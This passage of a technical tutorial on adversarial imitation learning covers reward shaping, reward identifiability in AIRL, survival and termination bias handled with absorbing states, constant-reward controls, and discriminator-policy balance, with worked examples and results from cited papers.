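γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from a state s to the next state s'. This is reward shaping, and the three authors proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment.

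In the proof, the added terms cancel along an episode. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on, so every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. The last one is zero if terminal states have a potential of zero, and in an endless task discounting shrinks it to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

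They also proved a converse, that no other change to the reward is safe without knowing the environment's dynamics (the rule for which state follows each action), except multiplying the reward by a positive number. Suppose two actions lead to the same next state and a bonus favours one of them. If the true reward slightly favours the other action, the bonus reverses the choice.

In the corridor of ten rooms, let the potential Φ be the return that a flawless agent can expect from each room: 1 in the tenth, 0.9 in the ninth and 0.39 in the first. After shaping, every right door earns 0 and every wrong door earns −Φ for its room. An agent learns much faster with this feedback in each room, but the shaped reward now only identifies which doors to avoid. If someone rearranges the doors, the shaped reward becomes incorrect, while a reward of 1 for leaving the tenth room still describes the task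 correctly.

### Two actions that swap their effects

Fu and colleagues give a smaller example with three rooms. In the start room, action a leads to a goal room and action b leads to a trap. Either room leads straight back to the start, and the agent earns +1 on leaving the goal and −1 on leaving the trap. With γ = 1 and potentials of 0 for the start, 1 for the goal and −1 for the trap, shaping moves each reward one step earlier:

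| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start room, action a | 0 | +1 |
| Start room, action b | 0 | −1 |
| Leaving the goal | +1 | 0 |
| Leaving the trap | −1 | 0 |

A round trip through the goal earns +1 under both rewards, and a round trip through the trap earns −1 under both. Recordings of a demonstrator that chooses *a* therefore support both rewards equally.

Now suppose action a leads to the trap and b leads to the goal. An agent trained on the true reward learns to take b, because that reward depends on the room. An agent trained on the shaped reward still gets +1 for a, so it takes a and loses one point of true reward on every round trip.

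AIRL's unrestricted f has the same defect. It converges to log π_E(a | s), so it stays higher for a than for b regardless of where those actions lead.

### How much the demonstrations leave open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards that fit a known policy π. They assume a demonstrator that maximises reward plus λ times its policy's entropy. Pick any function v that assigns a value to each state. Exactly one reward then produces the policy π and makes v the value of each state:

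f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')],

where E averages over the possible next states. The demonstrations thus leave one free number per state. The corridor has 40 pairs of a room and a door, so a reward for each pair takes 40 numbers. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per room, or 30 in all, because the four probabilities in a room add up to 1. Ten numbers stay free however many demonstrations there are.

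AIRL's log π_E is the member of this set with λ = 1 and v = 0 everywhere. Under that reward every state has the same value, so a new agent has no reason to prefer one state over another and can only repeat the demonstrator's actions.

Random outcomes make the reward more ambiguous if the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose a gamble succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 0.5 for both, so both rewards lead to the same behaviour. If the chance of success rises to 90%, the gamble is worth 0.9 under the first reward but still 0.5 under the second. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that if a policy that maximises reward plus entropy is completely known, the only remaining ambiguities are shaping and redistributing reward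 among outcomes without changing the average. Recordings also don't determine the reward for steps that cannot occur in the environment.

A perfect demonstrator reveals less about the reward than one that makes mistakes. Its recordings show which action is best but not by how much, so a flawless run through the corridor is consistent with a penalty of either 0.01 or 100 for a wrong door. A demonstrator that makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones also gives information about the size of the penalties.

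### AIRL's state-only reward and its conditions

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to build f from two functions:

f(s, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Here g is the reward and h accounts for the shaping. Since g depends only on the current state, it is the same for every action taken in that state, regardless of where the action leads.

The proof compares the definition of f in terms of g and h with the value of f at the optimum. At the optimum, f equals the demonstrator's advantage, which in a deterministic environment is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), where r is the true reward and V(s) is the value of state s. If the two expressions agree for every possible step, then g = r and h = V, each up to a constant. Anyone reusing the reward keeps g and discards h.

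This result holds if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic (each action in a given state always leads to the same next state), and all states are linked. It also requires training to reach the optimum and the demonstrator to have maximised reward plus entropy.

Many robot tasks break the first condition, because their true reward includes a penalty for large motor torques, which a function of the state alone cannot express. Usually no state-only reward fits such a demonstrator. Cao and colleagues show that one exists only if the demonstrator's preference between any two actions matches the difference in value between the states they lead to. With 16 states and 4 actions, this gives 48 equations for 16 unknown values. They suggest a least-squares fit when there is no exact solution. A large remaining error would be a sign that the true reward depends on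 actions.

If the environment is not deterministic, the same action can lead to two different states. The value of f then depends on the next state through h, but log π_E(a | s) does not, so the two can match, as the proof requires, only if h is equal in both states. Fu and colleagues treat f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

Two states are linked if some third state can reach either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The three-room example fails this condition. The goal and the trap are linked because the start leads to both, but the start is linked to neither, because no room leads both to the start and to another room. As a result, the true rewards of 0 for the start, 1 for the goal and −1 for the trap are not the only state-only rewards that fit. With γ = 0.9, rewards of −1.8, 3 and 1 give the same return for every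 round trip.

The two sets of rewards can favor different behavior once the environment changes. If someone locks the goal and lets the agent stay in any room indefinitely, the agent should wait at the start for 0 per step under the true reward, but walk into the trap and stay there for 1 per step under the alternative. If the demonstrator had been able to wait at the start, the start would have been linked to the other rooms, and the demonstrator's choices between waiting and leaving would have ruled out the alternative.

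Linked states are not enough to recover the reward when transitions are random. Cao and colleagues criticise Fu and colleagues for not stating precisely what the available actions must be able to do. If the agent has only one action, for example, its behaviour provides no information about its reward, even if random transitions link all the states. A state-only reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions of the state whose expected value at the next step is the same whichever action the agent takes. Recovery fails in the three-room example because a function that is 0 at the start and 1 in the other two rooms also has this property. In deterministic environments, the condition is equivalent to all states being linked.

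### Transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested recovery on problems with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities, small enough to compare the learned reward with the true one state by state. The true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state. State-only AIRL recovered it up to a constant, while a version whose reward could depend on the action learned a shaped reward. The random transitions put these problems outside the conditions of the AIRL proof. However, the problems almost certainly met the exact condition of Cao and colleagues, because randomly drawn probabilities almost never give a non-constant function of the state the same expected next value under every action.

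In harder tests with simulated bodies, Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment and then used it to train a new policy in a changed environment. In the maze, a point had to go around a wall on the left to reach a goal, and on the right after the change. The four-legged ant learned to run and then had to move with its two front legs shrunken and disabled. The scores are mean returns on the true reward over five runs.

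| | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's policy, transferred unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Trajectory-level version, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Trajectory-level version, state-action | −40.2 | −44.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The state-action reward did no better than GAIL's old policy, because it led the agent back to the route the wall now blocked. On the ant, only the state-only reward produced any forward movement. The new policy turned the body to face forward and crawled on the hind legs, a gait the demonstrator had never shown, but it earned only 41% of the return from training on the true reward.

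In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) repeated both tests and found nearly the same shortfall. Their state-only AIRL scored 175.5 on the crippled ant, again 41% of the score of a policy trained on the true reward (432.7). They attribute the gap to the missing torque penalty, without which the agent moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. They used a small neural network for g, so the simple linear function that Fu and colleagues used is a less likely cause of the shortfall.

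EAIRL, the method the paper proposes, scored 348.4 on the ant with a reward that depends on both states and actions. EAIRL also trains the policy to seek states where its actions strongly influence what happens next. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes, but action-dependent rewards alone cannot explain the gain, because AIRL with a state-action reward scored only 46.1 in the same test.

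The state-only restriction can also make the imitator worse. On Half-Cheetah, with the environment unchanged, Fu and colleagues' state-only version scored 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for the unrestricted one. Qureshi and colleagues found a much larger drop on their version of the task, from 1,826 to 121. Someone who needs both a strong initial policy and a reusable reward may have to train twice, once with each form of f.

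### The choice of policy optimiser

Later studies often reported that AIRL's rewards transfer badly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of this to the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL's training loop. Several of those studies had used soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Zhang and colleagues compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from fresh runs and limits how much each update can change the policy.

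On four simulated movement tasks, AIRL with SAC imitated faster and better than AIRL with PPO. Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the learned rewards transferred, using three maze tests and two ant tests, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, and worse than those learned with PPO. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy on it with SAC beat the alternatives in all five tests and came close to training on the true reward. This combination also gave consistently good results with rewards saved at six different points late in training. How well a policy imitates is therefore not a reliable way to judge the learned reward.

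Their explanation is less convincing than their results. They prove that SAC leaves an extra term in the learned reward, which depends on the demonstrator's policy and therefore on the old environment. But their proof assumes that the demonstrator maximised reward alone. The extra term does not arise in Fu and colleagues' proof, which assumes that the demonstrator maximised reward plus entropy. Another possible cause is that SAC adds an entropy bonus to AIRL's reward, f − log π, which already includes one.

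Zhang and colleagues also propose replacing the linked-states condition with one on P, the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy. They require P − I to have rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. In their counterexample to the old condition, a middle state leads to itself and to two other states with probability 1/3 each, and the agent can never leave either of the other two once it enters. All three states are linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2.

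However, the new condition does not settle whether the reward can be recovered. The three-room example satisfies it, with a rank of 2, even though two different state-only rewards fit the same behaviour. The condition can also fail when the reward is recoverable. Suppose the agent in Zhang and colleagues' counterexample has a separate action for each of the three destinations. The environment is then deterministic with all states linked, so by Cao and colleagues' theorem the reward is recoverable. The problem is that P averages over the actions, and the information about the reward lies in the differences between them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the rank in practice, because the dynamics are unknown.

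### Better data for recovering a reward

A second environment can supply the missing information. In the three-room example, if the demonstrator switches from a to b after the swap, that rules out any reward attached to action a. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, are enough to determine even an action-dependent reward up to a constant, if the two differ enough and the demonstrator's reward stays the same. If they are too similar, small errors in the estimated action probabilities can become large errors in the reward. Demonstrations in two different mazes are therefore more useful than twice as many in one maze to a laboratory that wants a reward it can use in other environments.

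How many environments a learner needs also depends on who chooses them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for a learner that can watch the demonstrator in any environment. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so at low precision, going from a thousand states to a million roughly doubles it. Few real projects have that much freedom. The paper also gives a simpler method for learners with a restricted choice of environments.

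A known deadline can help in a similar way. With one step left, the value of what comes afterwards no longer depends on the reward being inferred, so the demonstrator's action probabilities reveal differences in immediate reward. Cao and colleagues show that changes in a demonstrator's behaviour as the deadline approaches can determine the whole reward up to a constant, if the reward does not change over time and the actions are varied enough.

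People's judgements are another source of information about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between short pieces of behaviour can determine the reward of every possible step in the environment. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and people whose mistakes follow a particular pattern, with more errors when two pieces are close in value.

### Checks before reusing a learned reward

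Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity in the learned reward harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Fine-tuning uses the true reward, so someone who keeps only the imitator does not need to recover the demonstrator's reward. The following checks are for someone who plans to train on the learned reward again, alone or combined with the true one.

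1. Hold the learned reward fixed and train a new policy on it from a random start in the original environment. Fu and colleagues warn that a reward from the end of adversarial training may fit only the latest policy's behaviour and be hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce this problem, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well.
2. Repeat the training in a changed environment, and run the old imitator there too. If the old imitator still does well, the change was too mild to test the reward.
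3. Use several random seeds and several saved versions of the reward, since one good result could be luck.
4. Train another policy on the true reward in the changed environment, with the same algorithm and the same number of steps. Without that comparison, the ant's score of 130.3 would have looked like a success.

Someone who has the true reward can also compare it directly with the learned reward. If the learned reward will be reused in the original environment, the comparison can use pairs of trajectories with the same start, end and length. Shaping adds the same amount to both returns in a pair, so the difference in learned returns should match the difference in true returns, up to one scale factor shared by all pairs. The pairs should include bad trajectories, because two near-perfect demonstrations with the same start and end would have similar true returns.

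A reward can pass this test and still fail in a changed environment, as the shaped reward in the three-room example does. To work in a changed environment, g itself should equal the true reward, up to one scale factor and one constant, in every state, including those that only the new agent will visit. If the true reward depends on actions, g cannot meet this condition, and the error measures how much of the task g leaves out.

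## Removing the learned reward's bias toward long or short episodes

If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to each step's reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every return shifts by the same amount. If the agent can influence the length, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. Some discriminator rewards have the same effect because their sign never changes. GAIL's −log(1 − D) is always positive, so it encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while log D is always negative and encourages the agent to end it. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these effects survival bias and termination bias.

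Both biases come from the convention that the reward is 0 after an episode ends. This makes sense for a true reward, because the agent can earn nothing more once the task is over. But a learned reward has no natural zero point. If all its values are positive, the agent gets more by prolonging the episode, and if they are all negative, it gets more by ending the episode early.

### A loop that earns more than the demonstration

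Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show the problem in a task with three states. The start leads to a middle state, and from there the agent can go on to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to the start. The demonstrator goes straight to the goal in two steps. Suppose the learner goes back once before finishing, which takes four steps. The best discriminator then depends on how large a share each step has in the two sets of data:

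| Step | Demonstrator's share | Learner's share | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

Direct route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

Route with one loop: 0.69 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The step back gets the lowest reward the formula allows, yet the loop still earns more because the agent collects the first reward twice. (The paper's own figures use base-10 logarithms, which scale all the rewards equally and lead to the same conclusion.)

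A more confident discriminator would hardly help. For the direct route to earn more than looping, the step to the goal would have to earn about 50 times as much as the first step, or 34.5, which requires 1 − D to be about 10⁻¹⁵. An imitator trained this way would also be a poor initial policy for fine-tuning, because an agent that keeps looping never reaches the goal, where the true reward is.

Jena and colleagues derive a general threshold for the discount factor γ, assuming an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for the demonstrator's action and 0 for any other. Alternating forever between the demonstrator's action and another one then earns more reward than finishing whenever γ is above 0.618. A lower γ would prevent the loop, but even at 0.618 a point scored on the tenth step would count for only 0.013, so distant goals would barely affect the agent's choices.

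### Why AIRL's reward can make an agent quit

AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. In the three-state task it is 0 for the first step, 0.69 for the step to the goal and strongly negative for the step back. It therefore correctly favors the direct route, which earns 0.69, over the loop, which could match that only if the step back earned slightly more than 0.

Early in training, a discriminator can easily distinguish an untrained policy from the demonstrator, so nearly every step gets a negative reward. If D is 0.1 at every step, each step earns −2.2. With γ = 0.99, an episode of 100 steps returns −139 and an episode of five steps returns −10.8. A walking robot whose episode ends when it falls can therefore improve its return by falling at once. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained with AIRL's reward commonly end episodes early instead of imitating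 the demonstrator.

With the best discriminator, AIRL's average reward is minus the reverse KL divergence between the learner and the demonstrator, so its pressure to end episodes early fades only as the learner gets closer to matching the demonstrator. GAIL's survival bias remains even when they match, because its reward is still 0.69 per step.

### Learned rewards for absorbing states

An absorbing state is one that the agent enters when the episode ends and then never leaves. Ordinary implementations give it a reward of 0 without saying so. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), the method that Kostrikov and colleagues propose, learns its reward from the demonstrations instead:

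1. Add an extra number to every state, set to 1 for the absorbing state and 0 for all others. Set the rest of the absorbing state's numbers to 0.
2. In every demonstration and every run of the learner that reached a terminal state, redirect the last step into the absorbing state. Then append a step from the absorbing state to itself.
3. Train the discriminator on these added steps along with the others.
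4. Have the critic estimate the value of the absorbing state from its learned reward, as it does for any other state.

The return from the last ordinary step onwards becomes r + γrₐ / (1 − γ), where r is the reward for that step and rₐ is the reward for each step in the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried using this formula directly in training, but found it much less stable than letting the critic learn the value.

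In the three-state task, the demonstrator's data now contain three steps and the learner's data contain five. The absorbing state makes up 1/3 of the demonstrator's steps and 1/5 of the learner's, so D is 0.625 in that state and the agent earns 0.98 per step there, forever. The direct route earns 97.7 and the route with one loop earns 96.4. All the rewards are still non-negative, but the agent no longer loses reward by finishing, and each detour delays the absorbing state's reward.

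The same fix also works in the opposite case, where the demonstrator never falls. The absorbing state then does not occur in the demonstrations, so its D is close to 0. Falling therefore leads to almost no further reward under −log(1 − D), and to a long series of penalties under AIRL's formula.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the fix on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and no treatment of absorbing states, the agent failed completely. DAC quickly learned to imitate the same demonstrations, even though they were noisy and probably not optimal.

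DAC also reduces the number of environment steps by a factor of ten on average. GAIL trains on fresh runs and can need 25 million steps on standard control tasks. DAC keeps old runs in a buffer, trains on them repeatedly and recomputes their rewards with the latest discriminator. The discriminator therefore compares the demonstrator with a mixture of all earlier policies instead of the current one. Correcting exactly for this mismatch would require probabilities that are hard to estimate, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that training worked well without the correction.

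*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence for the absorbing-state repair. The researchers trained more than 500,000 agents with varied settings. In five of their ten tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops a pen, so good behaviour goes with longer episodes. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other reward formulas on these five tasks. Adding absorbing states removed that advantage, so much of what had looked like better imitation came from the reward's survival bias.

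With absorbing states enabled, AIRL's reward did best in every environment where the demonstrations came from a trained agent, and log D was only slightly worse. With human demonstrations of two hand-manipulation tasks, −log(1 − D) did best. The human demonstrators chose when to stop, but the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so it could not match their episode lengths under any reward.

Methods without a discriminator can have the same fault. IQ-Learn trains a critic directly on the demonstrations and derives the reward from it, but assumes that absorbing states give no reward. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) corrected this and several causes of instability, and its largest gains over earlier methods came in environments with absorbing states. *RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) adapted this treatment of absorbing states to a drone, for which both the goal and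 a collision are absorbing. After training only in simulation, the drone flew through real forests at an average of 7 metres per second, but the system had other new parts, so the flights do not show how much that change contributed.

### Neutral rewards and tasks with several endings

DAC has a weakness when an episode can end in more than one way, because success and failure both lead to the same absorbing state. In the three-state task, about 96 of the 97.7 points on the direct route come from that state. If a second exit led to it just as quickly, the agent would have only the reward for the last ordinary step to choose between the exits.

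Jena and colleagues instead recommend a neutral reward, which can be positive or negative, and use AIRL's formula with an ordinary discriminator. With their ideal discriminator, any action the demonstrator would not take now earns −R, so neither looping nor quitting can beat the demonstrator's route. They compared the rewards on five small grid worlds, using 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode early. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, even if it has skipped the red one, and DistShift ends at the goal or in lava. The table gives percentage success rates from 20 episodes for each of three training runs.

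| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| DAC | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |
| Constant 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant −0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |

DAC scored 26% on GoToDoor, which is what an agent would get by opening a door at random. A separate absorbing state for each kind of ending might solve this, but Jena and colleagues did not test this. The neutral reward did best overall, although its lead over log D on GoToDoor is too small to mean much with so few runs.

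The same neutral formula, AIRL's, can fail completely on simulated robots. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) compared eight formulas without absorbing states, on a scale where the expert scores 1. AIRL's formula scored 0.01 on Ant and about 0 on Hopper and Walker, while −log(1 − D) scored between 1.0 and 1.1 on all three. Both formulas did well on Half-Cheetah and Reacher, where the robot cannot end the episode by falling.

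The results likely conflict because an untrained agent does something right by chance more often in some environments than in others. A grid world has only a few actions, so a random policy often takes the demonstrator's and earns some positive rewards. Random torques on a robot's joints almost never look like the demonstrator's, and the robot soon falls. The argument of Jena and colleagues assumes that the discriminator already rewards the right actions and that the learner can find them. Neither assumption holds early in training on a robot. A neutral formula is therefore safest when combined with absorbing states, as the results of Orsini and colleagues also suggest.

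A positive reward can also fail on these robots. Wang and Li tried exp(D), which always lies between 1 and 2.7, and it scored about 0 on Ant. They suspect that because even the least convincing behaviour earns at least 1, the rewards for good and bad steps differ too little.

### Fixed-length episodes

Another solution is to run every episode for the same number of steps. A robot that falls stays in the simulation until time runs out, and the discriminator keeps scoring it while it is on the ground. Because no episode can end early, the sign of the reward no longer matters.

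The imitation library's documentation also recommends fixed-length episodes because the conditions someone chooses for ending an episode reveal a lot about the task. In the standard pole-balancing task, the episode ends when the pole falls, so an agent only needs to learn that the reward is positive. Absorbing states remove the bias but still let the agent use this information. By default, the library raises an error if someone tries to train GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a companion project that provides versions of common control tasks without informative episode endings.

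Fixed episode lengths also make it safer to reuse a learned reward. Even under ideal conditions, AIRL recovers the true reward only up to a constant. If episode length can vary, the wrong constant could teach a new agent to prolong episodes or end them early.

With fixed-length episodes, the agent spends many steps in situations where the outcome is already clear. Chirra and colleagues used fixed episodes of 1,000 steps for their simulated robots but not for the MinAtar games, where this made performance significantly worse. A real drone cannot continue after a crash, so its episodes cannot always run to a fixed length. A language model ends its own episode by producing an end marker, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, so a learned reward for every word would have to deal with the same bias. The methods in that survey control length with explicit penalties,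 such as one that grows the further an answer runs past a limit.

### The constant-reward control

An agent can score well on a survival task without imitating anything. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced GAIL's discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so every step earned a reward of 0.69. With no demonstrations or reward learning, the agent reached a return of about 1,000 on Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to stay upright. This was about a third of the expert's return and more than behavioural cloning achieved.

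In the corridor of ten rooms, each wrong door ends the episode, so the agent can learn the right doors in the first nine rooms from a constant positive reward alone. In the tenth room every door ends the episode, so the agent has to guess and succeeds in a quarter of its attempts. Without training it would succeed about once in a million attempts.

Anyone evaluating an adversarial imitator on episodes of varying length should therefore train a second agent that differs only in receiving a constant instead of the learned reward. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence of imitation. In the grid worlds, log D reached 85% on DistShift, but a constant of −0.69 reached 65% with no demonstrations. On RedBlueDoors the constant scored 0%, so the 83% for log D there must come from the demonstrations.

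The control should test both a positive and a negative constant reward. This is essential for AIRL, because D = 0.5 gives a reward of 0 and would hide the effect of the negative rewards early in training. If the method uses absorbing states, they should get the same constant as every other state. All policies then have the same return, so if an agent clearly outperforms random behaviour, the code probably has an error.

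*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a quick test for the direction of the bias. The agent can move between two states for ten steps or leave early through a third. In one version of the task, every state gives a reward of +1, so the best policy is to stay. In the other, every state gives −1, so the best policy is to leave. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the +1 version and did worse than random in the −1 version, while a third did the reverse. Two papers that report results for "GAIL" may therefore have tested implementations with opposite biases, so a reader needs to know the reward formula and how episodes end before comparing their scores.

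A biased reward can still be a reasonable choice when the bias suits the task. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*, a 2025 paper on walking robots, uses a discriminator reward between 0 and 1, which favours long episodes, and so staying upright. A robot that has to finish a job quickly would need a different reward or one of the corrections for this bias.

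## Keeping the discriminator and the policy in balance

Adversarial training can fail even when the reward formula is sound and episode endings are handled correctly, because the policy's reward comes from a discriminator that is still learning. Rewards barely differ between good and bad steps if the discriminator gets so far ahead of the policy that everything the policy does looks equally unlike the demonstrations, or so far behind that everything looks equally like them.

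### A discriminator that is too accurate

A policy can improve only if some of its actions earn more than others. If every action earns the same reward c, the average update to the policy's weights is zero:

Σₐ π(a | s) · c · ∇log π(a | s) = c · ∇Σₐ π(a | s) = c · ∇1 = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights.

A discriminator that classifies perfectly comes close to this case, because its D is near 0 for every step the policy takes. Under −log(1 − D), a step with D = 0.001 gets a reward of about 0.001 and a step with D = 0.0001 gets about 0.0001, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. AIRL's formula gives −6.9 and −9.2 for the same two steps. The larger gap helps only if the discriminator ranks bad steps correctly, and once the discriminator classifies every step correctly, its loss hardly depends on that ranking.

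A discriminator can easily reach perfect accuracy. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, studied Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL that trains simulated humanoids to move like recorded people. They trained a walking policy on 74 motion clips, froze it after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, and then retrained the discriminator against the frozen policy. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100% within 75 iterations, and its output for the policy's motions dropped to 0.

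A theorem by Arjovsky and Bottou, which Diwan and colleagues cite, explains this. If two sets of data lie on thin surfaces in a high-dimensional space, and the surfaces hardly overlap, some classifier separates them perfectly and has zero gradient on both. The humanoid's state has 105 numbers, but its joints and the laws of physics allow only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

AMP still produces good walkers in normal training, and Diwan and colleagues are not sure why. Their best guess is that the policy changes too often for the discriminator to learn to classify perfectly. If so, the amount of discriminator training between policy updates matters a great deal.

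The signs of this failure in the logs are a discriminator accuracy near 100%, a discriminator loss near 0 and an average D near 0 on the policy's steps, while the policy makes no progress. The simplest fix is to train the discriminator more slowly or less often. *C-GAIL* (2024) adds a penalty that pulls D towards 1/2, its value when the policy matches the demonstrator, and reports faster convergence with smaller oscillations. Another option is to add random noise to both the demonstrations and the policy's steps before passing them to the discriminator, so that the two sets overlap.

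### Logs that look balanced

A policy can imitate poorly even when the discriminator's accuracy is just above 50%. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a simulated version of Klask, a tabletop game in which two players move magnetic pegs to hit a ball. They froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's steps exceeded 75%. Its loss settled at about 0.68, close to the 0.69 that guessing gives, and its accuracy at 55–60%. By these figures training was stable, but the agent mostly drifted to the centre of its area. A peg fell into a goal in 20% of its episodes, compared with 16% for behavioural cloning.

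The researchers then tested the discriminator on steps from the demonstrations, varying only the distance between peg and ball. D fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had learned a sensible feature of good play. However, D ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, staying close to the ball would earn about 0.74 per step and staying far away about 0.69.

Sohm and colleagues warn that another difference, in speed, may explain the poor play. The demonstrator never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the learner could reach 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of its steps. The discriminator may therefore have separated the two by speed alone. But a discriminator that made full use of speed would have recognised almost every step of the learner, so an accuracy of 55–60% suggests that it was undertrained, possibly in part because of the freezing rule.

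An undertrained discriminator needs more updates per policy update. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial training to language models, warns that a one-to-one ratio makes the reward noisy and easy to exploit. Its method updates the discriminator several times per policy update, using examples from a buffer that also holds older ones. In the large study by Orsini and colleagues, doubling the discriminator's updates slightly improved results on tasks with a simulated hand.

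Anyone running adversarial imitation should therefore log both the discriminator's accuracy and the spread of its outputs over the policy's own steps. Giving the policy the same range of actions as the demonstrator also helps, because it removes differences like the one in speed.

### Memorised demonstrations and irrelevant features

With only a few demonstrations, a discriminator can memorise the recorded steps. It then gives a low D to any step that is not a copy of a recorded one, however good that step is. The training logs look the same as when the discriminator has found a real difference in behaviour, so checking for memorisation requires demonstrations it has never trained on. If D is nearly as low on these as on the policy's steps, the discriminator has memorised the recordings. A high D means it has learned something general about the demonstrator.

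A discriminator that memorises the demonstrations needs more of them, a smaller network or a regulariser, which is any addition to training that keeps a network from fitting its data too closely. Orsini and colleagues found that human demonstrations required more regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates than demonstrations from trained agents. They suggest this is because the quirks of human play are easier to overfit.

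Held-out demonstrations do not reveal whether a discriminator relies on an irrelevant feature, because they usually share that feature. If all the demonstrations come from one laboratory and the robot practises in another, the discriminator can tell the demonstrations from the robot's attempts by the colour of the table. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) calls such spurious associations a critical vulnerability of adversarial imitation from images. Its method constrains the discriminator's training so that the discriminator learns an informative reward. Robots trained this way learned difficult manipulation tasks from human demonstrations and camera images without any task reward, and the method clearly outperformed both GAIL and behavioural cloning.

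*SeMAIL* (2023) shows the effect on D directly. Its learner and demonstrator did the same task in front of different video backgrounds. An earlier method, V-MAIL, kept the background in the discriminator's input, and the discriminator gave the learner a D near 0 whatever it did. SeMAIL separates the parts of the image that matter for the task (here, a simulated cheetah's body) from the rest. Its discriminator gave a D close to 0.5, and the learner improved.

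A simple test for irrelevant features is to train a separate classifier on only the first frame of each episode. Neither the demonstrator nor the policy has acted yet, so if the classifier does better than chance, it is detecting differences in the setting rather than in behaviour. Cropping the image, matching the starting conditions or removing an input often fixes the problem.

Even actions can be a misleading input to the discriminator. On a door-opening task with human demonstrations, Orsini and colleagues got better results when the discriminator received only states. They suspect that the agent had to make the same movements at a different speed because its episodes could not be the same length as the human ones.

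### Copying only some of the demonstrated behaviours

In the earlier example of a demonstrator that passes an obstacle on either side equally often, the learner may end up always passing on the left, which is called mode dropping. The best discriminator then gives D = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3 on the left and D = 1 on the right. The reward on the right is therefore very high, but the learner never receives it because it never goes there.

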